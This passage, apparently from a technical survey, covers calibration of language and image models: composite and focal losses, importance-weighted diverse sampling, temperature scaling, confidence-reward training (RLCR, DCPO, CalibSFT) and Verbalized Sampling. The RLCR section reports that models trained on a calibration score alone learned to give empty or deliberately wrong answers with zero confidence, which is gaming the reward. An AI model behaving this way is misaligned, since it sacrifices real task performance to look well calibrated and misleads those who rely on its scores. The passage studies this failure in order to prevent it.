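*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) gives the example of the exponential loss, which penalises a score v by e^(−v) if the outcome is positive and e^v if it is negative. Its inverse link is 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)), so a score of 1.1 means a probability of 90%. Someone who used the more familiar formula 1 / (1 + e^(−v)) would read the same score as 75%.

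They also show how to find the inverse link for any smooth loss with two outcomes. Let a(v) be the slope of the loss when the outcome is positive and b(v) the slope when it is negative. At the best score for a belief q, the expected slope q · a(v) + (1 − q) · b(v) is zero, which gives

q = b(v) / (b(v) − a(v)).

For the log loss with an entropy bonus, v is the reported probability itself. If the report is 0.79 and λ = 0.5, then a is −0.603 and b is 5.424, so q is 5.424 / 6.028, or 0.90. This calculation is equivalent to the third formula in the table.

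The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has no such inverse. It penalises a score v by 1 − v for a positive outcome and 1 + v for a negative one, but never by less than zero. The best score is 1 whenever the believed probability of a positive outcome is above one half, so beliefs of 51% and 99% produce the same score.

Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016), in *Composite Multiclass Losses*, extended the theory to more than two outcomes. Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025), in *Calm Composite Losses*, identified several losses used in practice as improper and showed that suitable link functions map their outputs to true probabilities.

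### Focal loss

The best-studied case is the *focal loss*, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where easy background examples far outnumber the objects. If p is the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, the loss is

(1 − p)^γ · (−ln p).

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary log loss. With γ = 2, the first factor multiplies the loss by 0.01 when p is 0.9 but by 0.25 when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on examples where the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

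Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. An example from Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, shows why. Suppose 100 training examples look identical to the model, and 80 are positive. Each positive example pulls the prediction up and each negative one pulls it down, with a strength equal to the slope of its loss. Under the log loss, the pulls balance at 0.8, since 80 × 1.25 = 20 × 5. Under the focal loss with γ = 2, the positive examples pull with a total strength of 11 at 0.8 and the negative ones with 116, so the prediction falls until the pulls balance at about 0.63.

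The log loss pulls on an outcome's probability p with strength 1/p. The focal loss pulls with strength φ(p)/p, where

φ(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · p · ln p.

So φ is the strength of the pull relative to that of the log loss. It is 1 at probability 0, rises above 1, and then falls to 0 at probability 1. It rises because increasing a small p reduces both factors of the loss, which strengthens the incentive. It falls because the first factor has already removed most of the loss when p is large.

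Because φ rises before it falls, the focal loss can make a model either underconfident or overconfident. With γ = 1, φ peaks at a probability of 13.5% and returns to 1 at 36.8%. The model's reported probability for its top answer is too low if it is above 36.8% and too high if it is below 13.5%. Between those values, the direction of the error depends on how the other answers share the remaining probability. Distributions that split all their probability evenly among some of the answers are the exception and stay correct.

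With two outcomes, the top answer always has at least half the probability, so the only possible error is underconfidence. Overconfidence requires more than two outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, the top one has a true probability of 4.6%, and the others split the rest equally. With γ = 1, the best report for the top answer is 5.0%.

The balance of pulls also gives the correction. At the optimum, qᵢ · φ(pᵢ)/pᵢ must be the same for every outcome, or moving probability between two of them would lower the loss. Therefore

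qᵢ = (pᵢ / φ(pᵢ)) / Σⱼ (pⱼ / φ(pⱼ)).

In the example with 80 positives, the reported probability is 0.627 to three decimals. Dividing 0.627 by its φ gives 1.754, and dividing 0.373 by its φ gives 0.437. These sum to 2.191, so the recovered probability is 1.754 / 2.191, or 0.80. The correction has no parameters to fit, and it never changes which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

### How well the focal correction works

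Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tested the correction on small networks trained to choose among three classes, using artificial data with known probabilities. The networks trained with focal loss made about as many errors as one trained with log loss, but they were underconfident. Fitting a temperature left their probabilities far from the true ones, while the correction reduced both the KL divergence and the expected calibration error (ECE) almost to zero.

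They then trained image classifiers with 8 to 110 layers. The correction greatly improved calibration on photographs of house numbers. But it worsened calibration for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs of animals and vehicles. This is probably because overfitting had made that network overconfident, and the correction removed the underconfidence from the focal loss that had been offsetting it.

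Further tests supported this explanation. The correction helped less with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data or a larger network. Without the correction, the best γ on the full data rose from 0 for 8 layers to 2 for 110 layers, and reached 3 when the 110-layer network had a tenth of the data. In additional tests on 30 datasets, the uncorrected focal loss was mostly worse than the log loss, and the correction brought its ECE to a comparable level.

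Komisarenko and Kull later explained more exactly how the errors cancel. Training with the focal loss is equivalent to applying the correction to the model's output and then training on a particular proper loss. With two outcomes, the correction is close to temperature scaling with 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85. For γ = 2, the temperature is about 0.36, which changes a reported probability of 0.627 to 0.807, while the exact correction gives 0.80. They note that classifiers trained with log loss typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on new data, while common focal settings correspond to temperatures of 0.4 to 0.5. The product of the two is roughly 1, which is why many focal-trained classifiers need little further adjustment.

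Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, proved that the optimum is unique even with infinitely many possible outcomes. They also found that with four or more outcomes, the focal loss can push very rare ones below their true probabilities, although it is usually used to help rare classes. This happens because φ is close to 1 for very rare outcomes and higher for moderately rare ones, so probability can shift from the very rare to the moderately rare. In a small test, a network that judged from two coarse features whether a handwritten digit was a 1 gave outputs within 0.017 of the theoretical optimum. At least in simple problems, then, a network can get close enough for the correction to work.

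Researchers still disagree about whether focal training loses information. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 argument by Wang and colleagues that it may suppress information about which examples are difficult, leaving less for later calibration to use. This is consistent with the formula, which applies at the optimum, because a real network could lose distinctions before reaching it.

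### Reweighting deliberately varied samples

When the variety comes from the sampler, an analyst can correct the answer frequencies with *importance weights*. Park and Cho's *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* uses these weights to estimate how a model divides its probability among different meanings. Ordinary sampling wastes computation on repeats. If someone asks for a way to measure the Hubble constant, the universe's expansion rate, several samples may describe the same method.

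Their sampler steers each new answer away from earlier ones. At every step, it subtracts a penalty from the log-probability of each candidate token. The penalty is proportional to how similar the text so far, with that token added, is to the closest earlier answer. A second model measures similarity by estimating how likely each text is to imply the other.

The sampler then produces answer x with probability r(x) instead of the model's p(x). Each sampled answer gets the weight

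w(x) = p(x) / r(x),

and the estimated probability of a meaning is its share of the total weight. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, but the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Each A then has a weight of 1.5 and each B a weight of 0.25. If ten samples contain six As and four Bs, the total weights are 9 and 1, which restores 90% and 10%.

Moderate steering can make the estimate more precise, but strong steering makes it less so. The last column gives the number of samples needed for a given precision, relative to ordinary sampling, when that number is large:

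| Sampler's frequency of A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no steering) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 90 | 0.10 | 9.1 |

When each sample has a 5% chance of being A, a set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no A, and the estimate for A is then zero. The estimate is 90% if the set contains one A and 95% if it contains two. A few heavily weighted samples therefore determine the result.

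Long answers make this worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If two answers each have 50 tokens, and the ratio is 1.1 for every token of the first and 0.9 for every token of the second, the first counts about 23,000 times as much.

Park and Cho try to reduce the variance with a *control variate*, a second quantity that varies with the estimate and can cancel some of its noise. They use the model's log-probability of each answer. But their main formula subtracts the weighted average of these log-probabilities from each one and then takes the weighted average of the differences, so the adjustment is always zero. It would have an effect only if the subtracted average came from elsewhere, such as a separate set of ordinary samples.

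They report that the overall method matched or beat other ways of estimating uncertainty on four question-answering benchmarks and found more distinct meanings with the same number of samples. But the weights recover only the model's own distribution, so if training has made the model overconfident, the reweighted answers will be overconfident too.

### Fitting a temperature when the distortion is unknown

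An engineer can fit a temperature to held-out questions without knowing how training distorted the model. But even if training distorted every reported probability in the same way, one temperature may not undo the distortion exactly.

For example, an entropy bonus with λ = 0.5 turns beliefs of 0.7, 0.9 and 1 into reports of 0.636, 0.790 and 0.902. A temperature of about 0.60 restores the 0.9, but it turns the other two reports into 0.716 and 0.975. The 0.716 is close enough to 0.7 for most purposes, but the 0.975 implies a 2.5% chance of error where the original belief implied none.

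A fitted temperature may also fail on another task. Komisarenko and Kull trained the same type of network on three sets of images and chose the temperature with the lowest ECE for each:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Focal loss, γ = 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

With γ = 7, the CIFAR-10 temperature would change a reported probability of 60% on a two-option question to 72%, while the TinyImageNet temperature would change it to 62%. These temperatures are for image classifiers, but a language model's temperature fitted to trivia questions may also not suit legal or medical ones.

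Combining the focal correction with a fitted temperature gives more flexibility. On CIFAR-100, the combination lowered the ECE of the network trained with log loss from 3.01% to 2.13%. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) describes a similar two-step approach for language models. A separate classifier estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and *Platt scaling* then adjusts these estimates by fitting a curve to validation data. One version trains the classifier with focal loss.

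### When too little information remains

The exact formulas require the right coefficient, λ. Under an entropy bonus, a report of 0.79 corresponds to a belief of 0.86 if λ is 0.3, 0.90 if it is 0.5 and 0.97 if it is 0.8. If the algorithm rescales rewards, as GRPO does, the effective λ may differ from the one in the trainer's settings. Stopping training early causes a similar problem, because the model's report then lies somewhere between its starting point and the optimum.

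Less can be recovered after truncation. In the earlier top-p example, someone who sees only the outputs can recover the ratios among "mat", "floor" and "couch". If they know that p was 0.8, they can also infer that the three words originally had at least 80% of the probability, so "mat", which now appears 56% of the time, originally had between 44% and 56%. They can't recover the probabilities of the other words. Importance weights don't help, because they apply only to answers that the sampler produces.

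Some collapsed models are recoverable only on paper. With two possible answers, a correctness reward and an entropy bonus of weight λ, the belief is

q = ½ · (1 + λ · ln(p / (1 − p))).

At λ = 0.1, beliefs of 0.7 and 0.9 still give distinguishable reports of 0.982 and 0.9997. At λ = 0.002, the weaker answer's probability would be about 10⁻⁸⁷ for the first belief and 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for the second. Both are too small to store in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and no feasible number of samples would reveal the difference. A real training run would stop long before reaching either value, so the remaining differences in confidence would depend largely on when it stopped.

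## Can a model give varied answers and still state honest confidence?

If a model writes an answer and then states its confidence, a trainer can score the two separately. The answers can then vary, which is useful when a checker will pick the best of several attempts, while a proper scoring rule applies only to the stated confidence. The proof that a variety bonus distorts honest reports doesn't rule this out, because it covers a case where the bonus and the score depend on the same distribution.

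### Scoring the answer and the number together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models this way with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

1[correct] − (c − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier loss of the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

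If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence to state is therefore c = p. An honest model then gets an average reward of p², which rises with p, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If a model gives A a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance, its expected reward is 0.49 for "A, 70%", 0.40 for "A, 100%" and 0.09 for "B, 30%".

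The correctness reward is essential because a model trained on the Brier loss alone can reliably minimize it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this loss alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Other proper scores can replace the Brier loss only if they meet a condition. Let L(c, 1) be the loss for stating c after a right answer, L(c, 0) the loss after a wrong one, and w the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best with its most likely answer if

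L(c, 1) − L(c, 0) ≤ w for every c.

The left side is how much more the model loses for stating c when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Near c = 0, this difference can exceed the reward for being right, and an answer with a small chance of being right then earns less on average than one with no chance. For the Brier loss, the difference is 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1. For the log loss, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no fixed w is large enough.

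With w = 1 and the log loss, an honest model's expected reward is p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. This is 0 at p = 0, falls to −0.31 at p = 0.27 and returns to 0 at about p = 0.65. If the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

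Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. With the log loss, it soon answered "−1" with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was zero but its expected calibration error (ECE) was perfect. With the Brier loss, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

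On ordinary questions, the log version did not collapse, although its accuracy was slightly lower than the Brier version's (59.5% against 62.1%). A larger reward for correctness also reduces the problem. With w = 10, deliberate errors would increase the expected reward only when the best answer had less than about a 0.01% chance of being right.

### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

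| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR improved the model's calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained on maths instead, accuracy on maths was again nearly the same (72.7% with RLCR, 72.9% with the correctness reward), while ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward. On unfamiliar datasets, though, the maths-trained RLCR model was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the correctness reward (50.9% against 52.5%).

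Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from asking the model to discuss its doubts. Adding that discussion to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, which is still far below 0.34.

An ECE of 0.21 on new datasets is still large, and it matters more to someone who samples several answers. Damani and colleagues sampled repeatedly, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. For the RLCR model, it was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar datasets. The model could therefore give a user two contradictory answers and state, for example, 70% confidence in each.

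### Adding a reward for varied answers

Now suppose the trainer adds a diversity reward D(a) for giving answer a. It may depend on the other answers in the group, but not on the stated confidence. If answer a has a chance pₐ of being right, the expected reward for giving it with confidence c is

pₐ² + D(a) − (c − pₐ)².

The best confidence is still pₐ, because D(a) doesn't contain c. Damani and colleagues use the same argument to show that the correctness reward leaves the best confidence unchanged, and it works for any term without c. The diversity reward changes which answers the model gives, but each answer's honest confidence stays the same.

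For example, an entropy bonus of weight 1 on the choice of answer leads the model to give each answer a with probability proportional to exp(pₐ²), where pₐ is its belief that a is correct. If it believes A is 70% likely to be correct and B 30%, it answers A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. It should still write "70%" after every A and "30%" after every B. Varying its answers lowers its accuracy to 54%, from 70% if it always answered A, but its stated confidence remains honest and also averages 54%.

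A diversity reward can also multiply the ordinary reward, as it does in DARLING. A positive multiplier that depends only on the answers doesn't change the best confidence to state, but one that depends on whether the answer is right can. Suppose a trainer halves the Brier loss for right answers, perhaps to encourage unusual ones. Low confidence in a right answer is then penalized half as much, while high confidence in a wrong one is penalized as much as before, so the best confidence for an answer with a 70% chance of being right falls to 54%.

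The training algorithm can introduce a similar distortion without anyone intending it, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all the attempts at a question give the same answer and differ only slightly in their stated confidence, c. Raising c slightly increases the reward by 2(1 − c) per unit if the answer is right and reduces it by 2c per unit if the answer is wrong. Honest confidence is optimal because these effects balance on average when c equals the chance that the answer is right. But the standard deviation is proportional to the same amounts, so dividing by it cancels them, and each right group pushes confidence up as hard as each wrong group pushes it down. If the answers have a 70% chance of being right, there are more upward pushes than downward ones, and confidence drifts towards 100%.

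The effect should be weaker when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because correctness then accounts for most of the spread in rewards. Damani and colleagues left out the division for a different reason, which was that it might hinder learning from badly miscalibrated examples.

The measure of variety must also ignore stated confidence. If a classifier counts "Canberra, 85%" and "Canberra, 60%" as different outputs, the model can earn the diversity reward by changing only the number.

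### When the entropy bonus covers the number

An ordinary entropy bonus applies to every token the model writes, including the digits of its stated confidence, so it rewards unpredictability in that number as well as in the answer.

Suppose the model has given an answer with a chance p of being right, and it writes each confidence c with probability f(c). Its average Brier loss is

p(1 − p) + Σ f(c) · (c − p)².

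The first part is fixed once the model has chosen its answer. With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the model therefore maximises λ · H(f) − Σ f(c) · (c − p)², and the optimum is

f(c) proportional to exp(−(c − p)²/λ).

On a fine scale, this distribution is a bell curve centred on p with a variance of λ/2. At λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.07, so an answer with a 70% chance gets a number between 63% and 77% about two-thirds of the time. At λ = 0.002, the standard deviation is about 0.03.

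Away from the ends of the scale, the stated probabilities are right on average, but each may be off. If every answer had a 70% chance of being right, noise of this size at λ = 0.01 would produce an ECE of about 0.06, measured with narrow bins. Near the ends, the stated probabilities are also biased. When an answer is certain to be right, the stated probability can only be too low, so the model would write about 94% on average.

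These figures assume that λ multiplies the total entropy of the number. If a trainer averages entropy over a 300-token response, the effective weight on the number is 300 times smaller, and the noise at λ = 0.01 is less than half a percentage point.

The trainer can avoid the noise by applying the bonus only to the reasoning and the answer. A high sampling temperature also spreads out the stated confidence, so a program can generate the answer at a high temperature and then the confidence at a low one. Someone who has only a noisy model can ask for the confidence several times after the same answer and average the results. Averaging sixteen readings would reduce a standard deviation of 0.07 to under 0.02. Damani and colleagues tried averaging on their RLCR model, which had no entropy bonus, and it helped only a little because the confidences for a given answer already varied little.

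### Several answers in one response

A model can also give varied answers within a single response. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-8B to reason once and then list three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss of the three confidences. The model earns a further reward for following the format, which requires the answers to differ and, if a question has only one right answer, the confidences to total no more than 1.

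In theory, this rewards honest confidences. Each confidence appears only in its own Brier term, so the expected reward is highest when it equals that answer's chance of being right. At that confidence, an answer with chance p adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the best list contains the three most likely answers. The chances of mutually exclusive answers never total more than 1, so a model can report them honestly without breaking the format rule.

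The researchers compared four versions on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), HotpotQA with relevant paragraphs missing, and short programming tasks (MBPP). To get a set of answers from a single-answer model, they drew three independent samples. "Top answer" means the first on the list, or one sample from a single-answer model.

| Measure | Correctness reward, one answer | RLCR, one answer | Correctness reward, three answers | RLCR, three answers |
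|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus: correct diagnoses per set | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| DDXPlus: top-answer accuracy | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| DDXPlus: top-answer ECE | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA: top-answer accuracy | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| HotpotQA: top-answer ECE | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| MBPP: top-answer accuracy | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| MBPP: top-answer ECE | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

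The medical results are the clearest evidence that a model can offer varied answers with honest confidence. Three-answer RLCR found more correct diagnoses per set than single-answer RLCR, used about a third as many tokens (510 against 1,378) and had a top-answer ECE of 0.01. But a doctor who reads only the first diagnosis would be better off with the single-answer model, whose first diagnosis was right 55% of the time, compared with 43% for the three-answer model. One likely reason is that the reward counts correct diagnoses without regard to their order, so putting the best one first doesn't increase it.

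On MBPP, the three-answer models wrote nearly three distinct programs per set, compared with about two for the single-answer models. However, the test counts two programs as distinct if their syntax differs. In one example from Puri and colleagues, two of the three "distinct" programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and the only difference is that one stores the text in variables first.

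On HotpotQA, three-answer RLCR was much worse calibrated than single-answer RLCR, with a top-answer ECE of 0.31 against 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences sum to 100%. But so much information was missing that the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time, so honest confidences would usually sum to far less. For example, if the three answers had a 19%, 5% and 3% chance of being right, scaling them up to total 100% would raise the first to 70%.

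The reward penalises this habit, but training didn't remove it. One untested remedy is to let the model add "none of these" to its list and score that entry too. The confidences would then have to sum to one, so the habit would do no harm.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

RLCR's theorem describes the best possible outputs, but training could still have trouble reaching them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that it does, because the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a model that was trained only on correctness but also had to state its confidence.

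The paper supports this with a proof that gives each possible response y a fixed confidence φ(y) and defines the model's confidence on a question as the average of φ over its responses. If the model is overconfident and its correct responses tend to have higher φ, then raising accuracy and lowering average confidence require opposite changes.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the confidence attached to each response is fixed. Suppose a model gives a right response with 95% confidence half the time and a wrong one with 85% confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. If those confidences can't change, the model can lower its average confidence only by giving the wrong response more often. A model that writes its confidence can instead write lower numbers after the same responses.

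The proof's method for improving calibration also treats accuracy as a fixed target, but raising accuracy can improve calibration too. If the model in the example gives the right response 60% of the time, its average confidence rises to 91%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy still shrinks from 40 percentage points to 31. Raising accuracy shrinks the squared gap whenever the covariance between correctness and φ (0.025 here) is smaller than the variance of correctness (0.25).

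So the proof doesn't show that the two goals conflict in general. They could still interfere with each other in practice, because the same network produces both outputs and a noisy reward for one can disturb the other.

The proposed remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. This also keeps the calibration reward from influencing which answer the model gives, a benefit the paper doesn't rely on. The model therefore gains nothing from deliberate errors, even if the calibration reward uses the log loss. A trainer can add a diversity reward to the same design by applying it only to the answer tokens.

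On five maths benchmarks, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, and RLCR averaged 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. The model trained on correctness alone averaged 60.4% when it only answered, but 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes mostly from having to state a confidence, although DCPO seems to have avoided this loss. When the researchers removed the separation from DCPO, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258.

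DCPO's confidence reward can favor overstated confidence. It penalizes the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and a target, which is halfway between the response's own correctness (0 or 1) and the share of right answers in its group. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then about 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. Under absolute error, the best confidence to report is the median target, 85%. Under squared error, it would be the average target, 70%, which matches the model's accuracy.

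The paper's theorem assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the loss that DCPO uses. But this bias may not have been the main source of error. A version that used only the group's share as its target should suffer much less from the bias, yet its ECE was higher, at 0.209.

Later evidence also weakens the case for a trade-off. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model, Qwen3-8B, on questions from the same maths collection. Across eight maths benchmarks, accuracy was 64.2% with a correctness reward, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO, while ECE was 0.315, 0.145 and 0.122 respectively. On eight general benchmarks, the three methods were equally accurate, and RLCR had a slightly lower ECE than DCPO (0.312 against 0.324).

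Damani and colleagues also found that separating the rewards didn't always help. They took a model already trained on correctness and applied the Brier reward only to its discussion of uncertainty and its confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for ordinary RLCR. They suspect the earlier training made the model a poor starting point. Separating the rewards therefore seems a sensible safeguard, but not a requirement for accurate and calibrated answers.

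### Models that state only a few numbers

Wang, Luo and colleagues mainly study a different obstacle. Before any confidence training, models give the same few high confidence values whatever the question. The researchers sampled ten responses per maths question from each of three open models. Many of the answers were wrong, but fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. They call this initial distribution of stated confidence the model's *confidence prior*.

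Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99% of its responses and "30%" in the other 1%. Most groups of eight responses then contain no "30%". Wang and colleagues prove that the average push on each number is proportional to how often the model writes it. The push towards "30%" is therefore about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model wrote the two numbers equally often.

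This matches what they saw when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell, but the model's confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted probability among a few confidence values it used often, until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The tendency for confidences to sum to one in Puri and colleagues' experiment looks like the same problem, since a model that rarely produces a total of 0.3 is rarely rewarded for it.

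Their remedy, *CalibSFT*, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The trainer samples 50 responses to each question and replaces each stated confidence with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right responses get 80% and wrong ones 30%. The trainer then picks equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model trains on the full range of confidence levels. The model learns to state confidence from every response, but learns reasoning only from correct ones.

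Averaged over a question's responses, these targets equal the model's chance of solving it, so they are honest for the question as a whole. They are less accurate for individual responses. If a response's reasoning makes it 90% likely to be correct on a question the model solves half the time, its expected target is only about 70%. Picking equal numbers of examples for each target distorts the averages further. Neither error should matter much if the next stage uses a proper score, because the fine-tuning is meant only to make the model try more numbers.

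Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.145 to 0.086 on the maths benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the general ones. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 82% to 86% on maths, and accuracy rose by nearly two points. ECE also fell for the other four training methods tested.

These findings complicate the advice to keep entropy bonuses away from the stated confidence. A bonus on the confidence makes the final numbers noisy, but early in training it could make the model try numbers it would otherwise never write. A trainer could apply the bonus at first and then reduce it to zero, which would remove the noise from the optimum. No one has tested whether that would work as well as CalibSFT.

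### Are the probabilities in Verbalized Sampling beliefs?

Users can get varied answers with written probabilities by prompting a model, without any training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the repetitiveness of chat models to *typicality bias*, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. To counter it, they use a prompt that VentureBeat quotes as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." They report that this produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as a direct request.

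The written probabilities look like the confidences in multi-answer RLCR, but the model has not been trained with a score that rewards honest ones. It is also unclear what they are probabilities of. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with five jokes, with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%. A program then draws one. The probabilities sum to 100%, leaving none for any other joke, so they make sense as weights for choosing from the list but not as the chance that the model, or a person, would tell each joke.

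Zhang and colleagues suggest another version of the prompt for more unusual output, which tells the model to give five responses that each have a probability below 0.10. The prompt then partly determines the probabilities the model states, so a model that writes "0.07" may have found an unusual story or may just be following the instruction.

Asking a model to list several answers may matter more for variety than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking for all the answers to a question. With the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possible answers in up to 100 responses, compared with 76.3% for a similar prompt without probabilities. With a different prompt format, adding probabilities lowered its coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, adding probabilities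 helped slightly in both formats with up to 100 responses.

Small models may also be poor at writing the distributions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to sample from specified distributions and measured how far its outputs were from the targets, with 0 as a perfect match. Verbalized Sampling reduced the median distance only from 0.589 to 0.518. The paper notes that Zhang and colleagues saw larger gains in larger models, so this result may not apply to larger models.

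Some evidence suggests that the probabilities models write carry information. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues, in an appendix, correlated written probabilities with how often answers such as state names appear in a large body of text. But correlation doesn't test calibration, because written probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20% would correlate perfectly with true frequencies of 4%, 3% and 2%. *Hearsay or Fact?* also describes separate work in which models wrote probabilities for the possible answers that summed to one. This improved the Brier score and ECE on several question sets, but made both worse for a four-billion-parameter model on olympiad problems.

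Other researchers have compared written probabilities with what models do. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) estimated one demand curve from the token probabilities behind a model's choices and another from the choice probabilities it stated, and the two differed markedly. Such a mismatch doesn't show which measure is better. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), the frequencies from ten samples were better calibrated than written probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini but less well calibrated for GPT-5.4-nano.

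*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) concerns models that can describe the distribution they should produce but keep giving the same few outputs. This mismatch can be the reason to have a model write out the distribution and let a random number generator draw from it.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a sharper test of whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. If it does, an observer who already knows the stated probability should learn nothing more about the truth from the model's action. Suppose a model states a 60% chance of rain on many days and advises taking an umbrella on some of them. If it rains on 75% of the umbrella days and 45% of the others, the advice reflects information that the stated probability leaves out, so the model can't have been acting on a belief of 60%.

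For factual questions, a developer could run this test on Verbalized Sampling, or train the written probabilities with a proper score, as Puri and colleagues do. For jokes, stories and invented names, a probability could be honest only as an estimate of some frequency, such as how often people tell a joke, and the prompt would have to specify which frequency.

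## Can training aim at the right spread of answers directly?

A trainer who knows which distribution the answers should follow doesn't need a reward for variety. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a model that matches them has the right amount of variety, and a bonus for more would move it away from that split. The hard part is choosing the target distribution and checking whether the model has reached it. The target can come from examples of what people say or from a reward.

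### Too narrow or too varied

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compare how often two outputs of a model coincide with how often two answers from the target population do. If p is the model's distribution and q the target, their *collision ratio* is
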